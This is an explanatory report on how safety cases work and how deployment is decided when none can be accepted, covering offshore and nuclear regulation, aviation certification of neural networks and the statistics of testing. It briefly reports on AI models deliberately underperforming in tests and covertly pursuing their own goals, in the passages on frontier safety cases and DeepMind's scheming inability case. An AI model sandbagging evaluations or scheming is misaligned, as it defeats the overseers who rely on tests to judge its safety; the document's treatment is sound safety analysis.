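# Deployment decisions when no accepted safety case can be built

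## What is a safety case, and what does it mean that none can be accepted?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases before they build or start up something dangerous, and a regulator or another responsible body decides whether each case is sufficient. If it is, the safety case is accepted. In some industries, companies may not operate a system without an accepted safety case.

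Software that learns has disrupted this arrangement. A driverless car recognises pedestrians with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, get nearly all their behaviour from training. For many of these systems, nobody has produced a safety case that the responsible body has accepted, but somebody still had to decide whether the car could carry passengers or whether the public could use the model.

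### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Safety engineers more often use the terms claims, arguments, evidence and context, which mean much the same.

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels between the buildings of a fenced factory site at no more than 10 km/h. It finds people with a camera and a learned component, a trained neural network. The owner claims that the robot is safe enough to run there without an attendant. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the owner splits it into smaller claims.

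| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 10 km/h | A separate speed governor cuts the motor, whatever the other software commands | Circuit design, bench tests of the governor |
| It can stop within 2.7 metres | Half a second of delay plus braking at 3 m/s² | Brake tests, wet and dry, with a full load |
| It notices anyone in its path at 4 metres | The network finds people in pictures like the ones it will meet on the site | Scores on test images |
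| It stays on the site | The fence is continuous and the gate shuts by itself | Inspection of fence and gate |

The last part of the case is its context: daylight, no ice, a closed site, and staff who know that the robot is there. For automated vehicles, these stated conditions are usually called the operational design domain (ODD). If the owner sends the robot onto a public road with children and snow, the case no longer applies, even though its test results are all still correct.

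Three of the four rows are ordinary engineering. At 10 km/h the robot covers 2.8 metres a second, so it travels 1.4 metres during the delay and another 1.3 while braking, and a few days on a test track will confirm these figures. The row about noticing people is harder. Scores on test images show only how the network did on those images, so the owner needs a further reason to believe that it will do as well with someone unlike anyone in them, such as a man in a yellow raincoat crouching behind a pallet.

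Somebody also has to decide what counts as "the robot". *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this step as drawing a system boundary, with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside. If the owner leaves the gate outside the boundary, nobody has to show that it shuts. If the boundary includes every lorry that visits the site, the owner must answer for drivers he can't control.

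The middle column of the table distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results. According to Buhl and colleagues, a case has to argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and it is not enough to show that the developer followed good practice or ran the best available tests. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. The work also begins long before the decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, with testing as only one step. The robot's speed governor is one such decision, since the owner chose 10 km/h partly to keep the stopping distance short.

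### Where the practice came from, and who does the accepting

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale caught fire, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965. Older rules specified what operators had to build. An operator could follow every rule without working out how the whole plant might fail, and the rules lagged behind the technology. Under the new approach, the regulator set the goal, and the operator chose how to meet it and had to justify that choice.

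Other industries followed, mostly after disasters of their own. The most relevant here is the explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, and regulations made in 1992 put this into law. Acceptance is strictest under their successor, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a new production platform must normally submit the case six months before operations start, and may not start operating until the authority has accepted it. The authority can later demand revisions. If it does not accept them, it may suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

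In practice, acceptance seems to involve a long correspondence between regulator and operator rather than a single verdict. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator that assessed the cases, covers the first two years. By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent operators 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In the sample that HSE analysed, about 10 per cent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. Half of the rest led to a clearer argument and half to extra information.

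Who accepts a safety case varies. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, also take a safety-case approach. But the rules leave each country its own system of approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts the European Union, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

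Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is working with the industry on best practice, but wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements.

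An accepted case can still be wrong. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case but was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review, said the causes included the outsourcing of the safety case, which had produced "a large amount of paper", and a history of fuel leaks that had alarmed nobody. There is also no firm proof that safety cases prevent accidents. HSE found evidence of a substantial fall in offshore risk, but only nine of the 21 companies it surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited the Cullen report. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

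### Three ways to be without an accepted case

"There is no accepted safety case" can describe three quite different states of affairs, and the sensible next step depends on which it is.

Sometimes there is no agreed method for showing that a system is safe. Engineers know what a sufficient argument for the robot's brakes looks like and how much testing it takes. They may not know this for its neural network, and then another thousand test images will not settle the matter, because nobody can say how many would be enough. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have described the same problem in frontier AI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, says that full and correct safety cases for such systems are not yet possible. The open questions include how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether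 a future model might deliberately underperform in tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases "an aspirational north star".

Safety cases are hardest to make for the most capable models. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that it is unable to do serious harm even when somebody tries to make it, and such arguments exist. But Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

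In other instances, a recognised form of argument exists but lacks adequate support. Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that one premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, rested on little more than an analogy. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model. A developer can try to fix such a weakness with better evidence or a narrower claim, but may discover that the claim is false.

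The remaining possibility is that the authority rejected a submitted case. Outright rejection is less common than one might expect. Up to March 1995, no offshore operator had asked HSE's governing body to review a refusal. The closest recorded example is a drilling rig whose owner failed to show that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the case, and the rig left the British market. An applicant whose case is rejected at least learns what was wrong with it. Rejection also requires an authority with the power to reject, so where a developer decides for itself, an absence of rejections does not show that its systems are safe.

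### How safe is safe enough?

Even a perfect account of the risk does not settle whether to accept it. Decision-makers apply different standards, and three come up repeatedly.

British safety law requires the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking any further precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Under equivalent safety, the new system must be at least as safe as one that complies with the existing rules. Under the third standard, a machine must only do better than the average human at the same job.

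Suppose that, on sites like the robot's, a cart that meets every rule and has a trained driver hits a person twice per 100,000 km, and that the average across all human drivers, including tired and careless ones, is four times. Three versions of the robot compare with these rates as follows.

| Version of the robot | People hit per 100,000 km | As low as reasonably practicable? | Equivalent safety? | Better than the human average? |
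|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without the cheap contact bumper that would halve the figure | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Better camera, still no bumper | 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy-load model with every affordable precaution | 5 | Yes, if the remaining risk is tolerable | No | No |

The version with the better camera beats both comparisons but fails the British test because its owner left out a cheap bumper. The heavy-load model does worse than the humans it replaces, yet its owner can argue that no practicable precautions remain. A strict reviewer might answer that keeping the human driver is a practicable precaution. Two honest regulators with the same data can therefore reach opposite decisions, so a regulator's finding that a system is safe means little unless one knows which standard was applied.

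Small changes in a criterion's wording can also change whether a system passes. The UN rules for driverless vehicles require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This is a stricter standard than matching an average driver. If competent drivers on the robot's site hit 2.5 people per 100,000 km, the basic robot would meet the average standard but not the competent one. The same rules require that there be no "unreasonable risk", but the draft that Sidley analysed set no numerical performance requirements, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever accepts the case.

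A comparison is harder to find for frontier models because no human does the same job for millions of people at once. One alternative is to set an absolute limit on risk. As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It is very hard to show that a model's risk is below that limit.

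### Deciding anyway

When no acceptable case is available, authorities and developers have mostly used four responses. They can refuse to deploy the robot. They can grant an exemption, which is legal permission to use a system that does not meet a rule, usually with conditions. For example, the site's rules require a driver, but the safety officer waives this for one robot for a year, provided that the owner reports every collision. They can set operating limits, which restrict the conditions in which the robot works. At 4 km/h it stops in under 0.8 metres, and at night the yard is nearly empty, so under these limits safety depends much less on the neural network. They can also use a staged rollout, in which the owner starts with one robot and expands to five and then fifty only if the results of each step allow it. Decisions often combine these responses, for example an exemption with a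 speed limit.

Waiting for a better case is also a decision with consequences. If the safety officer keeps the robot in its shed, people go on delivering the parcels by car, and on the figures above the average driver hits more people than the basic robot would. *Safety cases: success or failure?*, a paper on the method's record, argues that absolute safety is probably available only to a society that gives up hazardous activities and their benefits. Refusal can still be right, but whoever refuses has to weigh the harm and lost benefit that come with refusing too.

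The offshore industry faced the same choice when safety cases became law. The 1992 regulations let existing North Sea platforms operate without an accepted case until 30 November 1995, more than seven years after Piper Alpha, rather than shutting them until each had one. Eight months before that deadline, HSE had received 216 cases for existing installations and accepted 89.

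## Why could existing methods not certify learned components?

Regulators approve aircraft software using a detailed standard called DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. Aviation engineers do not usually call the result of following the standard a safety case, but it serves much the same purpose. The manufacturer presents evidence, and the authority decides whether to accept it. A neural network fails particular steps of this method, so aviation is a good example of a field with no agreed way to show that a learned component is safe.

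### How engineers show that aircraft software is fit to fly

The amount of work depends on what a failure could do. A failure of Level A software could bring down the aircraft. A Level B failure could kill or seriously injure a few people on board, a Level C failure could make the crew's job much harder, and a Level D failure would have minor effects. Level E software has no effect on safety.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a program that warns pilots of other aircraft. Under DO-178C the work goes roughly like this:

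1. Engineers write down what the program must do. One requirement might be to warn the crew if another aircraft would arrive within a minute at the present closing speed. The engineers break this down until a programmer could write code from it directly.
2. They link every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers call this traceability. If a reviewer finds a line with no requirement behind it, somebody has to explain why it is there.
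3. They derive tests from the requirements and run them.
4. They measure how much of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Full coverage is a check on the earlier steps, not proof that the program is correct. If tests based on all the requirements never run a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not exist. This works because programmers put different behaviour in different lines. A special rule for fast aircraft would need a line of its own, which a reviewer could find.

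### A network with two neurons

Now let a network do the same job. In this invented example it has two inputs, the distance d in kilometres and the closing speed v in kilometres per minute, both between 0 and 20. It has two neurons, each of which passes on its result if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v − 15)

output = h₁ − 3h₂

The program warns the crew if the output is above zero. The numbers came from training, so no engineer chose the 15 or the 3.

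| Distance (km) | Closing speed (km/min) | Time until they meet | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, correctly |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 seconds | 14 | 1 | 11 | Yes, correctly |
| 9 | 19 | 28 seconds | 10 | 4 | −2 | No, wrongly |

The first two rows are sensible tests of the requirement, and the network passes both. These two inputs are enough for complete coverage. Together they run every line of the code, and every decision comes out both ways, because each neuron is off once and on once and the program gives a warning for only one of the inputs. The Level A criterion requires no further tests because no decision contains more than one condition.

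The third row is a near-collision without a warning. At high closing speeds the second neuron outweighs the first, and the network gives no warning for nearly a fifth of the combinations of distance and speed at which it should. If the 3 were a 0, the network would be right everywhere, but the same two tests would produce the same coverage report. The numbers determine the network's behaviour, and structural coverage only measures the lines of code that multiply and add them. Counting neurons instead of lines would not help, since the second test alone activates both neurons.

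Larger networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that want such components approved.

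Traceability also fails. A patient reviewer could work out what the 3 does in a network of this size and object to it. But in a network with thousands of weights, the manufacturer can link a requirement only to the network as a whole, not to any particular weight, so nobody can identify the weights that serve no requirement.

The trouble often begins with the first step, writing detailed requirements. Engineers hardly need a network for a rule about distance and speed that they can state in one sentence. They want networks for jobs such as spotting a glider in a camera picture, where they can say what the component should achieve but cannot write the detailed requirements in terms of pixels. The training pictures take the place of those requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote more cautiously, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities,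 that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. Some networks are easier because they only imitate a slow conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the two.

### The industry's list of gaps

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee of aviation companies and authorities, which published a statement of concerns about certifying learned components in April 2021 (SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists three assumptions behind the existing standards: engineers work from knowledge they can write down as requirements or models, people design the software so that others can read and audit it, and the source code traces back to what the system is for. With machine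 learning, data replaces the written knowledge, people cannot directly understand the design, and its details do not trace to a functional need.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the same document. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional testing is poor at predicting or finding. Conventional parts of the aircraft also have to work with a component whose performance engineers can describe only in probabilities. The committee concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, but it did not propose to discard them, and everything built since then adds to DO-178C and its sister standards.

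Carmakers had a similar problem with ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It too expects engineers to write requirements, trace them to code and measure coverage, with stricter recommendations as the risk rises. It also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. When a network misses a pedestrian in low sun, arguably nothing has malfunctioned, because no part has broken and the code runs as written. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, in 2022, and published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. An aircraft manufacturer needs the authority's approval, so it cannot proceed without an agreed method. In the United States, ISO 26262 is voluntary and carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they could proceed without one.

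### Learning assurance

EASA addresses this gap with what it calls learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's guidance, which defines this as planned and systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalise, meaning that it works on inputs it has not met before. If nobody can read the weights, the reviewer examines how the developer produced them.

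Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side from small tests to tests of the whole aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. For the glider detector, the developer would first define the ODD, perhaps daylight, certain altitudes and a maximum range. It would then collect pictures that match the ODD, check their labels and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. After training the network, it would test it on pictures not used in training. Then it would convert the network to run on the aircraft's small computer and show that the conversion had not made it worse. The developer must also keep records that link each version of the network to its data and training runs, so that an investigator can look for the cause of an error.

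EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the ones its developer measured. One of the simplest results in learning theory gives this margin for an error rate measured on the training data:

margin = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here b is the number of bits needed to store the weights, n is the number of independent training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, a million examples and a δ of 1 per cent, the margin is 10.5 percentage points. A network that errs on 1 per cent of its training examples could therefore err on up to 11.5 per cent of new ones. With ten million weights, the margin exceeds 1,000 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

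Sharper bounds exist, but the easiest improvement is to measure the error on examples that had no influence on training. The term with b then disappears, and a million test examples give a margin of 0.15 points for a network of any size. EASA therefore has good reason to insist on independent data sets. The margin still depends on the aircraft meeting the same mix of situations as in the test set, and 0.15 points is far larger than the failure rates that aviation works with.

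To deal with the first of these problems, EASA asks for evidence that no safety gaps remain anywhere in the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes one approach the agency suggests, which is to divide the space of conditions into small cells and check the data and the network's stability in each. Six conditions, such as altitude, range and sun angle, with ten steps each, produce a million cells, but twenty conditions produce 10²⁰, which no developer can fill with data.

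So far EASA has mostly set objectives without specifying how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods a developer should use. An applicant may know that it needs a generalisation bound but not which bound the agency would accept.

### What a proof can settle

Testing checks only a sample of a network's possible inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network has a given property for every input in a range.

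In the two-neuron network, each neuron is either on or off, and once that is fixed, the output is a linear formula. A program called a solver can therefore take each on-off combination in turn and look for an input that breaks the property being checked. One such property is that, for closing speeds up to 15, the network warns whenever v is greater than d. In those cases the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the output is v − d, which is above zero. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Without the limit on closing speed, the solver would find a counterexample such as the third row of the table.

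The number of combinations of active and inactive neurons doubles with every neuron, so 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Useful solvers avoid examining most of them. Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, was a breakthrough because it could handle networks of this size. Researchers used it to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs. One property was that the network should not report the way as clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

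Later solvers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly by proving a much weaker property, which is that the answer for one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. This proof does not extend to the next picture, and it does not show that the answer is correct. It can hold even when the network has mistaken a glider for a cloud.

A proof also cannot show that engineers chose the right property. A network that warned the crew all the time would satisfy the rule about warnings, but pilots would soon ignore the warnings. The rule is also based on both aircraft flying straight, so it misses one that is about to turn. Proofs about conventional software have the same weakness. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false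 reading from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so proving that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

For perception, the lack of a formal specification is probably a greater obstacle than the network's size. Engineers can write properties about distances and speeds, but nobody has a formula over pixels for "there is a glider in this picture". Engineers can, however, surround the network with simpler monitors and fallbacks and prove properties of those.

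### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly because the EU's AI Act requires it to bring aviation rules into line with the Act. The proposal sets general standards for all kinds of aviation. EASA told Halldale, an aviation training publisher, for its *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define the operating domain, keep their data traceable and their data sets independent, and monitor performance in service. A safety-related system may not keep learning while in use. Its developer has to retrain it offline and put the new version through a controlled change process. The proposal also limits how critical a learned component may be at first. EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens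 first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

A second proposal, which was due in 2026, is meant to apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation and so connect them with the rules that manufacturers already follow. It had not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the first proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses to public comments. The maker of a flight-control computer, for example, therefore has no published text yet on what the second proposal will require. EASA's exploratory work has moved faster than its rules, and in June 2026 EASA (2026) released new draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present.

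The technical standard is late too. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering) to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The accompanying examples of how to use it are due in mid-2027.

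According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue, when it is published, will cover software only up to Level C, and only components that learned from labelled examples and no longer change. The committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for Levels A and B, which apply to the most safety-critical software.

The two main authorities also want different things from the standard. EASA worries mainly about whether it will be ready in time for the new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers build the component when it should focus on the finished component. The FAA wants evidence of the component's expected error, of how far its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and of what it does outside its ODD. The two-neuron network partly supports the FAA's position, since even perfect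 records of its training would not have revealed the missing warnings. But testing the finished component can also miss failures, because the evaluator still has to choose which inputs to try.

### Has anyone certified a learned component for aircraft?

No civil authority is known to have certified a learned component at Level A or B, and there is no agreed way to do so. EASA has said it will not accept learned components at those levels for now.

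Below them, it is less clear whether anything has been approved. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, which uses a neural network to detect objects such as other aircraft. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that EASA had a framework in place to certify, in 2025, a system that assists a human operator. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the agency's first formal approvals by the end of that year. But when EASA summarised its AI work for other authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, and mentioned no approval. There may still have been one, but a first certification would have been an obvious thing to include.

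In the best-documented success, a modest one, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, where a bad recommendation does little harm and the pilot can ignore it. The company described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and the two agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. Such an agreement settles how to seek approval but is not a certificate.

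Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the project as evidence that existing processes can certify learned components if the applicant supplies enough data. The evidence is weaker than it may seem because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing to source code at Level D, so the project did not have to solve two of the problems that stop a network at higher levels.

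People in the industry also disagree about whether a network's inner workings should matter. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who described the Collins project, argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, since pilots do not care whether it runs on a neural network. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Ford's view is easy to accept for advice on cruising altitude, which a crew can check against the fuel figures, but much harder to accept for a component that has to act in the last seconds before a collision. Nobody would have time to check that component, so the argument for its safety would depend almost entirely on its behaviour in tests.

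## How much can testing and operating experience prove?

If nobody can explain how a learned component reaches its answers, an alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, but as they become rarer, the number of trials needed soon exceeds what anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its trials, and that the result of one trial does not affect the next. It gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

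(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so

n ≈ 3/p

For example, to show that the delivery robot misses fewer than one person in 1,000, its owner must see it notice about 3,000 people in a row. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support the same claim, the tester needs a total of about 4.7/p trials if one failure occurs and about 6.3/p if two occur.

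The 95 per cent means that a system failing at rate p would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this robot is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

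Even that is a minimum, because good cars also have fatal accidents. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than the US average would have only a 9 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To demonstrate its advantage, the tester has to let deaths occur, count them and compare the rate with the human one. The distance this takes is

n = λ × (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 2.49 comes from requiring 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of recognising a fleet that really is better. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, halving the fleet's advantage roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock put it at 11 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement and 215 billion for a 5 per cent improvement.

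| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a fleet is 20 per cent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes happen often enough that robotaxi fleet records provide much stronger evidence about them than about deaths. A low crash rate is encouraging but indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid many minor bumps and still make a rare fatal mistake. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. In the US it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and it would be different by the end of a test lasting decades.

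Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe enough before they go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that nobody may therefore be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

### What a clean record allows

Imagine a company with 1,000 driverless cars, each of which has driven 50,000 miles without a death. That makes 50 million miles, and 3/n gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about five and a half times the human average. The company now wants to run 10,000 cars for another 50,000 miles each.

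| True death rate of the cars | Chance of no deaths in the first 50 million miles | Deaths to expect in the next 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human average | 76% | 3 |
| Equal to the human average | 58% | 5 |
| Twice the human average | 34% | 11 |
| At the upper limit, 6 per 100 million miles | 5% | 30 |

The clean record is weak evidence for distinguishing these cases. Cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a clean record a third of the time, and cars as dangerous as human drivers would not have one almost half the time. At the upper limit, about 30 people would die in the expansion, compared with five or six if human drivers covered the same distance.

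Thirty deaths is the worst outcome consistent with the record at this level of confidence, not a forecast, and an attentive company would stop long before then. If the cars drive their 50,000 miles in a year, a fleet at the upper limit would have its first death after 12 days on average. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have one after about ten weeks, so the company could not tell from a single death which kind of fleet it had. Starting with 2,000 cars instead of 10,000 would reduce the worst case to six deaths, compared with one for human drivers, but the company would learn more slowly.

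### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation requires much lower failure rates than road traffic. A catastrophic failure must usually have a probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, however, demonstrating that rate takes three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous flying by a hundred aircraft.

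In the same year, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

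They then considered two possible ways round the problem. One is to correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent bugs early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

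The other idea is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But independence is hard to show. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no such event, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Shared failures are likely because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

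Civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good engineering practice under DO-178C instead of demanding statistical proof that software has no dangerous design faults. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate systems. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, which an operator can feasibly run.

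### Counting what was known beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually have other evidence, for example from simulations, inspections and earlier versions, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it. They start with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini show what happens with almost no prior knowledge. In their model, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will last a further time t with probability

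t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The same record supports 99 per cent confidence for only about the next ten hours. To predict further ahead, an assessor needs to start with strong beliefs that the system is reliable. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours after a test of only 1,000, the assessor essentially has to believe that before the test.

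With so little evidence from failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can contain unjustified assumptions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

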